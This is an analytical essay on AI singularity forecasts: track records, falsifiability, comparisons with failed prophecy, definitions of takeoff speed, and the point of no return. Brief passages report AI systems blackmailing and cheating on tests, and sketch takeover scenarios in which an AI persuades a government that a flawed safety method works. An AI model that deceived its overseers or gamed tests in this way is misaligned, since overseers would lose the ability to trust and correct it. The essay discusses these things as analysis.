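A popular explanation for the dates is that forecasters want to live forever. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that humans would be able to copy their minds into computers. She plotted each person's predicted date against the year that person would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks said that the two matched in every case, but Maes didn't keep the data.

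Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, revived the idea in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope among people who write about the singularity. Kelly's law holds that most of the favourable predictions about future technology give dates within the predictor's lifetime. He collected all the singularity dates he could find and reported an average of 2040. Half of the dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100.

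That is weak support even with such a generous lifespan, and some of the dates misrepresented what people had predicted. Kelly's list gave 2004 for Bostrom and 2005 for Yudkowsky, both already past when he published it. Bostrom had spread his estimate over the whole century and beyond, and 2005 was only the early end of Yudkowsky's range. Kelly listed 2070 for Minsky but left out his range of 5 to 500 years.

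Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people predict that AI will arrive at about the time they expect to die. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the sixty years around that date, about 17 percent would have fallen in that range.

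AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used forecasters' ages to test whether people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. If they do, a 30-year-old should expect it in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about 10, so age and waiting time should have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

Kelly's looser version may still be true even without wishful thinking. A 40-year-old who expects AI in 20 years has placed it within their lifetime, even if they simply think 20 years is the right answer. AI Impacts adds that wishful thinking might be stronger in forecasts of mind copying, the subject of Maes's talk, because that technology could save the forecaster's life directly. Maes's lost data would therefore have been the best test for wishful thinking.

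### How good is Kurzweil's record?

Kurzweil has made far more checkable predictions than most futurists, and his reported accuracy ranges from 94 percent to 7 percent.

| Grader | Predictions | What counts as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
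| The same volunteers | The same statements | True | 27% |
| An independent reviewer | A list on Wikipedia | True as written | 7% |

The first four rows concern Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* breaks the first count down into 89 predictions entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 ten years off and 1 "just wrong". "Essentially correct" meant the prediction came true within a few years of the date. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil later reviewed all 147 of the book's predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct.

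The 42 and 27 percent come from the same volunteer judgments, which shows how much the rule matters. Of the 531 judgments, 11 percent were that a statement could not be classified, and leaving those out raises the 42 percent to 48. The gap was even larger in a similar exercise on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. About 12 percent of the individual votes were "true", but when the votes on each prediction were averaged, only 3 of 105 predictions came closest to "true".

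The 7 percent and the 86 percent are not directly comparable because the two graders used different lists of predictions. Still, much of the difference comes from the independent reviewer's stricter rule, which gave no credit for predictions that came true late. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil wrote that by the end of the decade computers would disappear as separate objects and displays would be built into people's glasses. A lenient grader could give him credit for the smart glasses that went on sale later, but a strict one would mark the prediction wrong because in 2010 almost everyone who used a computer was still looking at a separate screen.

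None of these scores accounts for how difficult the predictions were. Kurzweil was right that cochlear implants would be widely used in 2019, but their use was already growing steadily when he predicted this. A forecaster can raise a percentage by adding such safe predictions. The volunteers' 27 to 42 percent is probably the fairest summary, since Kurzweil did not choose the grades and many of his statements were specific enough to be proved wrong. He has done worse on longevity escape velocity, a subject closer to his Singularity. In 2001 he expected it within ten years, and by 2024 he had moved the date to around 2030.

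### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
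| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

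The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. They expected the event to take about three decades, but it happened in less than two years. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

He blames two mistakes for his slow forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly assumed it would fall partly back to the old trend. He also misread the shape of the curves. A score that doubles every few months goes from 2 percent to 4, 8, 16 and then 32. A forecaster who sees the first step as a gain of two points, and expects the same gain each time, predicts 10 percent instead of 32.

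All these forecasts covered the same boom, so they are less independent than they look. Anyone who expected the 2024 speed-up to fade would have underestimated progress on most of the tests. The review is good evidence that forecasters misjudged this period, but weaker evidence that they always underestimate progress.

Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. The misses recorded in AI Forecast Ledger include a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. By May 2026, AI had come close to that share at Anthropic.

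*AI 2027* set its technical milestones too early but underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Part of the difference comes from when errors become visible. A prediction of human-level AI for 2017 was clearly too early by 2018, but if it arrives in 2035, a prediction of 2100 can't be shown to be too late until then. So far, the only errors in the record of singularity dates are therefore dates that were too early. A forecast of a test score can prove too slow well before its date, as Todd's forecast for FrontierMath did when AI scored 40 percent at the end of 2025, a year early.

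The events also differ in how many abilities they require. A test score measures one kind of ability, while human-level AI needs all of them, so its date depends on the slowest to develop. If it required ten separate abilities, each with an independent 80 percent chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of having all ten by then would be 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. A forecaster who judged by a typical ability would predict a date much too early, even if AI was passing most tests faster than anyone expected.

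Most of the early forecasts in AI Impacts' list relied too heavily on the growth of computer hardware, which was the easiest part to predict. Waltz, an exception, allowed a further twenty years for the software, and his date has not yet passed.

People who publish a date for the singularity usually think it is close enough to be worth writing about, while surveys also reach people with no interest in writing about it. In most of the surveys from 2009 to 2014 that *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists, the median year for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050. Those dates are well after the ones Voss and the young Yudkowsky gave, and none of them has arrived yet.

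## Falsifiability: what a failed date does and does not refute

Many sceptics think the failed dates discredit the whole idea of a singularity. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Predicted dates for the singularity keep passing without one.
2. Believers respond by choosing later dates.
3. Believers would accept nothing as evidence against the singularity.
4. Therefore the singularity is not a serious hypothesis.

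The argument is strong against some believers. It is weaker against the idea itself, because people can defend a true idea badly.

### Do the dates fail, and do they move?

The sceptic is right that the predicted dates that have passed were too early. But Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, doubts that this record settles much. He notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and that Malthus's population disaster and the Y2K computer bug also failed to bring catastrophe, yet someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Y2K is a doubtful example because programmers spent years repairing software before the date, and when people act on a warning, it may fail only because they prevented the harm.

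Much of the apparent movement in Singularity dates comes from different people making different forecasts. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2045, and Vinge committed to a fixed range, 2005 to 2030. Some believers do move their dates, however, as Kurzweil has with longevity escape velocity.

A forecast can be correct even if its date keeps moving. In an online argument about failed singularity dates, one participant called receding dates a potential warning sign. Another replied that fusion power is always 25 years away, but so is the decay of an atom of promethium-145. The atom's chance of decaying in any year is just under 4 percent, however old it is, so the average wait is always about 25 years. The response was that physicists expect this of the atom, but if they had said that a sample would decay by a fixed time, then kept postponing that time without changing their theory, something would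 be wrong with the physics.

That answer seems right. Physicists know the decay rate because they have measured it in enormous numbers of identical atoms, whereas AI has only one history. A forecaster who doesn't know the yearly chance should lower the estimate after each quiet year. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this, puts the chance of success next year, after n failures in a row, at

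1/(n + 2)

The rule also implies that after n years without success, there is an even chance of success within the next n + 1 years. That means 23 more years after 22 without success, and 33 more after 32, so the forecast date should move 20 years later over those 10 years. A forecaster who always says "25 years away" moves it only 10 years later, so by this rule the forecast eventually becomes too early.

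Laplace's rule has faults of its own, such as giving a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of trying, before there is any evidence. Tom Davidson started from the rule in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, but found severe problems with it and developed alternatives. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors*, his central estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. He treated the years without AGI as failed attempts and deliberately used very little other evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, called the method useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial". That is a fair objection to taking the 8 percent literally, but not to the principle that repeated failure should lower the estimate.

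### "By 2030" and "some day"

Waiting until the end of 2030 can refute the claim that a singularity will happen by then, provided that someone has written down what counts as one. No finite wait can refute the claim that a singularity will happen some day. The dated claim implies the undated one, but not the other way round, so the undated claim can still be true when the dated one fails.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. The claim that a singularity will happen "some day" is not falsifiable, but it can still be true. The prediction that somebody would some day prove Fermat's last theorem was also unfalsifiable, and it came true when Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it. A singularity would refute the claim that one will never happen, but no amount of waiting could confirm that claim.

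Popper also attacked what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws of development from which people can foretell the future. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, applies his criticism to forecasts like Kurzweil's, which use exponential curves as the laws. Perone doesn't object to making such forecasts, only to treating them as science. In a passage Perone quotes, Popper says prophets run little risk of being exposed because they can always retreat to less sweeping predictions, and "the boundaries between these and augury are fluid".

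Two of Popper's other arguments apply more directly to predicted dates. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he wrote that a trend is not a law, and that a trend lasting for centuries can change within a decade. His example was population growth, and population later departed from the Doomsday curve in much this way. He also argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict scientifically because people cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow.

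Both arguments count against predicting a date by extending a curve. They are much weaker against a conditional claim, such as that AI progress will accelerate itself if the returns to research are high enough. The argument about knowledge also counts against a confident claim that the singularity will never happen, since that is a forecast of what people will fail to discover.

### How much a quiet year is worth

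A failed date can lower the probability of a singularity without refuting it. Suppose a forecaster turns Vinge's range into numbers by spreading a 90 percent chance evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030 and leaving 10 percent for later or never. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years have passed. If nothing has happened, the remaining four years hold 0.9 × 4/26, or about 13.8 percent, of the original probability. The only other possibility is the 10 percent for later or never, so the chance of a singularity by 2030 is

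13.8 / (13.8 + 10) ≈ 58%

The table applies the same calculation to other years.

| Nothing by the end of | Chance by 2030 | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 90% | 3.5% |
| 2015 | 84% | 5.6% |
| 2020 | 78% | 7.8% |
| 2026 | 58% | 15% |
| 2029 | 26% | 26% |

The two columns move in opposite directions. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes the same pattern in searches. If a letter is probably in one of eight drawers, each empty drawer should make the searcher less confident of finding it at all, but more hopeful about the next drawer. A believer who says after two quiet decades that the singularity is more likely next year than ever before may therefore be reasoning correctly, but should also be less sure that it will come by 2030.

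How fast confidence that AI is possible should fall as years pass without it depends on how the forecaster spread the probability over time. A commenter in the forum thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011) worked this out for three people who begin 90 percent sure that AI is possible. One spreads the probability evenly over 2000 to 2100. Another expects AI around 2050, with a standard deviation of ten years. A third assumes that AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, with an average wait of 50 years from 2000. The table shows how sure each should still be, including some years calculated here with the same formulas.

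| No AI by | Even spread | Around 2050 | Same chance every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 86% | 90% | 83% |
| 2050 | 82% | 82% | 77% |
| 2070 | 73% | 17% | 69% |
| 2080 | 64% | 1% | 65% |

One commenter concluded that early failures should barely weaken a forecast unless the forecaster was highly confident of an early date. A forecast of AI around 2050 loses almost no credibility if AI has not arrived by 2030, but nearly all of it if AI has not arrived by 2080. A precise forecast is more useful than a vague one partly because we learn much more when it fails.

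A constant yearly chance can also be compared directly with "never". If the chance of a singularity were 5 percent every year, the probability of 22 quiet years would be

0.95^22 ≈ 0.32

If a singularity is impossible, 22 quiet years are certain. If its yearly chance is 5 percent, they have a probability of about 0.32. The quiet years therefore favour "never" by 1/0.32, or about 3 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should now give the 5 percent hypothesis about a 24 percent chance. It would take 59 quiet years to favour "never" by 20 to 1, or about 300 if the yearly chance were 1 percent.

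These calculations use only the time that has passed without the event as evidence. A forecaster in 2026 also knows that AI has been passing most tests sooner than experts expected, which could easily outweigh a factor of three. If the event would kill everyone, the calculations also raise the dispute over what survivors can learn from surviving.

The starting odds can matter even more. Freddie deBoer argues that it is absurd to expect a singularity within one's own lifetime, because a 100-year life is a tiny part of some 300,000 years of human history. Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replies that this reasoning works for asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any century, but not for inventions. On a logarithmic scale, about 20 percent of all economic growth has happened in deBoer's lifetime. After considering other measures, Alexander puts the chance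 that history's greatest advance falls within that lifetime at 15 percent. He doubles this for a singularity because there have been two changes on that scale, farming and industry.

Two past cases are a weak basis for a 30 percent estimate, and a stricter definition of the singularity would lower it. But deBoer's method gives 0.03 percent, which is much harder to defend. Alexander adds that people should drop such starting odds as soon as they have better evidence. For example, few people are born in Los Angeles, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should be nearly certain it was born there.

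### Theories that survive by adjustment

Scientists rarely abandon a theory after one failure, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought they were often right not to. He divided a research programme into a hard core, which its supporters protect, and a belt of assumptions they are willing to change. A change is progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of which come true. A programme degenerates if its supporters only explain failures after the fact.

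When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Both proposals were the same kind of adjustment, and only further observation could show that one was right and the other wrong.

Believers in an intelligence explosion hold that machines can overtake people and then keep improving themselves. In Lakatos's terms, this is the core of their theory, and their assumptions about hardware, software and dates form a protective belt that they can revise without giving up the core. By his standard, they may blame slow software for a missed date if doing so leads to a new prediction. Waltz's forecast of about 2037, which allowed extra time for software, meets that standard because it can still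 be proved wrong. *AI 2027* did even better because it published quantities in advance, and its forecasters then graded themselves on the results.

Correct predictions about AI's abilities don't necessarily support the claim of an intelligence explosion, because steady progress under human direction might produce the same test scores. A correct prediction supports the claim only if such steady progress would have led to a different result.

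In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar criticism of predictions of extinction. They focus on a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI trained with anything like present methods will have alien aims and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and his co-authors argue that a theory of training is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only how future superintelligent systems will behave, and nothing about earlier ones. They work at an AI company that critics accuse of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

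Barnett and colleagues object in particular to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence from current systems. The book discounts friendly behaviour because developers trained for it, but counts blackmail and cheating in tests as signs of alien drives. This objection is reasonable unless Yudkowsky and Soares can say what behaviour would count against their theory. But Barnett and colleagues also argue that the evidence contradicts the theory, because people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. If so, the theory does make a prediction about current systems, and the objection should be that it is wrong. The essay is most convincing when read as describing two versions of the theory, a testable one that fits the evidence poorly and an untestable one that its supporters retreat to.

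### Declaring that it has already happened

When a predicted date fails, a believer can redefine the singularity as something that has already happened rather than postpone it. In an interview reported in The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be ‘very obvious’* (2011), Vinge joked that if 2070 arrives without a singularity, there will still be believers, who will say, "It happened and you never noticed it!"

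Vinge thought a real singularity would be too spectacular to leave any doubt. He suggested two signs of it, which were events that no human can explain and people who say it has happened and can demonstrably outperform you at everything. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he was more cautious, allowing that even the beginning and end of a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, might be debatable. Obviousness is therefore a usable test only for a sudden singularity. If the singularity is slow, the 2026 claims that it has arrived could be premature, or they could be early reports of something historians later accept.

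The remedy is to choose the definition of a singularity before looking at the result. Anyone who chooses it afterwards can always claim that one occurred, because some large change will have happened in the meantime.

Religious groups have redefined their predictions in much the same way. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, describes the Universal Link, a movement that expected a visible event involving nuclear energy by Christmas morning 1967. Nothing visible happened, but a year later one leading member wrote of a great outpouring of spiritual energies over the previous twelve months. Melton uses the term spiritualization for when believers replace the visible event they predicted with an invisible one that nobody can check.

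Melton builds on the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt, who listed three responses to a failed prophecy. A group can set a new date, blame something that interfered, or claim that the prophecy came true at least in part. Singularity forecasters have done all three, though setting a new date or citing an obstacle is sometimes honest.

### The comparison with failed prophecy

Writers often compare belief in advanced AI with religion. MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* likens waiting for AGI to waiting for the Second Coming, or for the UFO that the Heaven's Gate cult expected. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls talk about AGI "downright eschatological", like a prophecy of the end times. These comparisons describe how people talk, which is poor evidence about what machines will do.

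A more specific version of the sceptical argument relies on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer. When neither came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. The book reported that committed members then believed more firmly and began actively recruiting. If people generally react this way, a sceptic can explain why belief in the singularity survives its failed dates.

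In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's followers had been seeking publicity and recruits for months before the flood date, and the group dissolved after the date passed. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prediction.

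The researchers had also shaped what they claimed to observe. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority. On the night the prophecy failed, he criticized Martin's first explanation and went outside, then came back and said his doubts were gone. She wrote the message calling off the flood only after that. Another observer faked messages from extraterrestrials.

Studies of Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses had already cast doubt on the book, since they found no surge of recruiting after failed predictions. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that because surviving groups are easier to find and study, scholars overestimated how often groups survive. The most common outcome in the published cases was the end of the group.

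Kelly's evidence about the recruiting and the interference is strong, but the evidence that belief collapsed is more mixed. Martin's chief follower, Charles Laughead, told the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds like Melton's spiritualization. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. He also doubts that flaws in one study greatly weaken cognitive dissonance, the theory that people try to reduce conflicts between their beliefs and their experience.

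Kelly anticipates this objection and argues that only belief in the flood prophecy would count, since a general belief in UFOs never depended on it. The same distinction applies to Yudkowsky, who disowned his early dates but still expects machines to surpass people. It is reasonable to keep a broad belief after a specific prediction fails if independent evidence supports the belief. Martin had only more messages from space as evidence, whereas anyone can test whether AI is improving.

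The religious cases are therefore weaker evidence for the sceptic than they used to be. If Kelly is right, failed dates usually destroy a group, so continued interest in the singularity needs another explanation. He also finds that groups do better when they base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on private revelation. By analogy, forecasts that cite public data on computers might keep their audience after several failures, regardless of their quality.

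### What would make a prediction refutable

Some believers have said what would change their minds. In the forum thread *Can AI going FOOM be "surprised" and revised*, a sceptic asked how data could surprise people who expect explosive self-improvement, and when they would turn to other problems. The conditions in one reply were no singularity by 2100, or none within a few years of the first smarter-than-human AI. In the 2011 thread on fading confidence, another commenter said that if fifty years passed without humanlike AI, and no disaster had stopped research, that would be a reason to take seriously the view that minds do something ordinary computers cannot.

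These answers contradict the premise that believers would accept nothing as evidence, but they are poor tests. Most of the people in the discussion will be dead by 2100. The condition about smarter-than-human AI may be met sooner, but whether today's systems already meet it depends on the definition, so nobody can say whether the "few years" have begun.

It would help more if forecasts stated what we should observe along the way. Vinge gave some signs in his 2007 talk, where he imagined that the singularity fails to happen because nobody can write the software. Programming would remain a job for human engineers, ambitious software projects would fail ever more spectacularly, and demand for better hardware would fall until Moore's law stalled without reaching a physical limit. The evidence in 2026 is mostly against this scenario, since AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and investment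 in AI is booming. But Vinge attached no numbers or dates to his signs, so a believer could have explained away a decade of poor progress.

A milestone can provide more evidence than many quiet years. Suppose believers give an 80 percent chance that AI will pass some test by 2028, and sceptics give 20 percent. If AI fails, that result was four times as likely on the sceptics' view (80 percent against 20), which is stronger evidence than 22 quiet years at a 5 percent yearly chance. If AI passes, the evidence favours the believers by the same factor. Both sides must state their probabilities in advance, and those probabilities must differ.

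A refutable prediction of self-accelerating AI might have two parts. First, by the end of 2028, AI at one laboratory will do AI research without human help, as well and as cheaply as people do. Second, within three years of that date, software efficiency at the laboratory will be doubling at least twice as fast as before, and still speeding up, without more staff or chips. The forecaster would name a judge with access to the laboratory's records, and would give up the claim that today's methods lead to an explosion if the judge found that either part had failed.

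Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. *Theory‐Refuting Findings in Psychology* (2025) argues that he, Popper and other philosophers of science paid too little attention to what people lose by ignoring results that refute a theory. Researchers who spend ten more years on a failing idea cannot spend those years on a better one. Setting a date for giving up limits that loss, even though it doesn't prove the idea false.

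The forecaster also has to separate "later" from "never". In the example based on Vinge's range, these two outcomes together get the remaining 10 percent. If the forecaster gives 5 percent to each and 2030 ends without a singularity, the forecast for 2030 has failed, but the chance of a singularity at some later date is 50 percent. If the forecaster had given 9 percent to "later" and 1 percent to "never", that chance would be 90 percent, the same as the original confidence in a singularity by 2030.

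## Takeoff: how the criterion moves the forecast

The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters who expect machines to overtake people also disagree about whether the takeoff will be fast or slow. "Fast" and "slow" need definitions as much as "singularity" does, because a takeoff can be slow by one measure and fast by another.

### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

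Under a widely used test proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano and quoted by AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with 100 percent for doubling in one year. A slow takeoff therefore means that the world economy spends some years growing at around 20 percent a year before its growth reaches 100 percent.

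"Complete" means that the four-year period must end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two could overlap, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles usually falls within a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

A slow takeoff may still leave little time to react. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows by 3 percent a year.

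| Years before the first one-year doubling begins | AI's share of output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 4% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 23% |
| 1 | 25% | 52% |
| 0 | 49% | 100% |

In the four years before the one-year doubling begins, output grows by a factor of 2.2, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI goes from 1 percent of the economy to half of it in that time. The result is also sensitive to small changes in AI's growth rate. If AI output grew 3.3-fold each year instead of threefold, total output would grow by a factor of only 1.95 in those four years, and the takeoff would count as fast.

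In a slow takeoff, AI well short of superhuman is already transforming the economy, so the visible changes may start sooner than in a fast one. Many readers take "slow" to mean "far off", so *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. According to Kokotajlo in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Christiano once described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took a century, a slow takeoff would take one to ten years.

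### Timing the gap between two milestones

Other definitions measure the time between two levels of ability, without reference to the economy. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries, so a takeoff of three weeks fits none of his categories.

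In his report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson starts measuring takeoff earlier, focusing on the time between AI that has a huge impact but falls short of human level and AI that can do essentially all cognitive work. He thinks this earlier period is the more important source of disagreement. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives his prediction that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year. This forecast is a takeoff of about three years by Davidson's definition but less than a year by Bostrom's.

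Davidson's measure needs to weight work by its economic value in a fixed year. When AI makes some kind of work very cheap, that work loses economic value, so current weights would make the share of work that AI can do look smaller.

AI can also be capable of doing jobs long before it is widely used to do them. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" between the first AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and the time when AI does half of them. The post gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten. If the gap is ten years, a takeoff could finish by Bostrom's measure before most offices had changed much.

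### One future, several singularities

In a hypothetical future, everyone agrees on the facts. AI automates AI research in year 0, and a lab builds superhuman AI in year 2. World output grows by more than 30 percent for the first time in year 6. In year 7, either most people die or nobody does.

Some criteria also depend on the growth rates along the way. Suppose they are 3 percent in years 0 and 1, then 4, 7, 12 and 18 percent in years 2 through 5, and 35 percent in year 6. Suppose too that US output per person grows as fast as world output.

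| Criterion | Date of the singularity | When the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Year 0 | When the lab reveals it |
| AI surpasses human intelligence | Year 2 | When the lab reveals it |
| US output per person rises 15% in a year | Year 5 | Within months |
| World output rises 30% in a year | Year 6 | Year 7 |
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years | Year 7 or never | Year 7 |

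If year 0 were 2028, five people who agreed about the future could still date the singularity to 2028, 2030, 2033, 2034 and 2035, because each used a different one of these criteria.

Fitting a growth curve gives yet another date, because a hyperbola fitted to growth in years 5 and 6 reaches infinity late in year 7. If everyone survives, that date passes with output still finite. Self-acceleration has no clear date in this future. It might begin in year 0, if the returns to research are high enough, or earlier, while people still do some of the research.

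The definitions of takeoff speed differ too. By Bostrom's measure, the takeoff is moderate because it lasts about two years. Christiano's test has no result by the end of year 6, because output has risen by only 91 percent in four years. If everyone survives and output grows by 60 percent in year 7, output will have doubled over four years before doubling in any single year, so the takeoff counts as slow. If most people instead die on the first day of year 7 and the economy collapses, neither doubling happens and the test gives no result, even though the two futures were identical through year 6.

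Changing the speed of takeoff changes the gaps between the dates, and can also change their order:

| Event | Original | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Year 0 | Year 0 | Year 0 |
| Superhuman AI | Year 2 | Month 3 | Year 12 |
| Growth above 30%, if people survive | Year 6 | Year 3 | Year 8 |
| Mass death, if it happens | Year 7 | Year 1 | Year 20 |

In the faster version, a disaster would come before the boom, so the growth criterion might never be met. In the slower version, growth passes 30 percent four years before superhuman AI exists. This is possible because, as Erdil and Besiroglu calculated, an economy that can cheaply add human-level AI workers doesn't need superhuman ones to grow that fast. Someone using the growth criterion would therefore date the singularity four years later than someone using Vinge's criterion in the original version, and four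 years earlier in the slower one.

### The point of no return

Most of these dates may be too late for anyone who wants to change the outcome. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that forecasters should instead look for the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. He cites Toby Ord's remark that we should focus on "the time when you can do something about it", not on when the disaster happens.

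Kokotajlo gives three examples in which AI does not yet rule anyone:

- A lab has superhuman AI that it keeps confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals who don't believe in the danger will soon release their own.
- Fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that nobody can win enough political support to slow them down.
- AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that governments and AI projects no longer listen to warnings.

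Suppose that in year 1 of the imagined future, the lab's AI designs a flawed safety method and persuades the government that it works. The deaths come six years later, but year 1 was the last chance to prevent them, so governments that waited for deaths would have perfect evidence too late to use it. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate, they would have to start in year −2, before any criterion in the table had been met.

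Smaller harms could still be useful warnings. Kokotajlo calls them warning shots and hopes for failures that people can learn from before a catastrophic one. But a warning shot has to do much less damage than would meet a death threshold.

#### Why it could come before growth

Kokotajlo thinks faster economic growth and the point of no return are unlikely to arrive together, because they may result from different advances in AI and follow them after different delays. Speeding up the whole economy takes AI that is cheaper than people at many jobs, along with new factories and products. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive for that, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. To bring about the point of no return, it might only need to persuade officials to ignore the people calling for more safeguards, many of whom would already have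 powerful opponents.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. He argues that European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while growth in world output picked up only around 1850. This overstates European control, since Indigenous peoples still held much of North America then, and Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies. Even so, much power had shifted to Europe before growth statistics would have shown anything unusual.

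Kokotajlo accepts that growth could also speed up first, by years. The disagreement affects how to read today's growth statistics. Some people told him that a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2032 implied nearly a 50 percent chance of 8 percent world growth by 2025. World output grew by 3.5 percent that year, so by their reasoning transformative AI by 2032 should now seem much less likely. Kokotajlo's view implies that the figure is only weak evidence, because AI can become capable years before the economic effects appear.

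#### A better idea that is harder to measure

Kokotajlo would also replace Christiano's growth test. He calls a takeoff slower to the extent that the period before the first potential point of no return has warning shots, a variety of AI systems, widespread concern about the risk, many competing projects, and a world already changing in strange ways. Two of his scenarios show how much the two tests can differ.

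| Scenario | Kokotajlo's definition | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable weaker AI alarms everyone for years, but takes so long to spread that growth jumps from 3% to 300% | Slow | Fast |
| A government project builds AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought; it quickly outmanoeuvres its critics, but is too expensive to transform the economy at once | Fast | Slow |

Kokotajlo admits that his definition has no precise resolution criterion, but he would rather make the right idea more precise than accept a precise measure of the wrong thing. That preference is reasonable for someone choosing a career or writing a law, but the definition won't settle a bet, because the point of no return depends on what people could have done, which no instrument records. Influence may also fade over several years, and he allows that this may already have begun.

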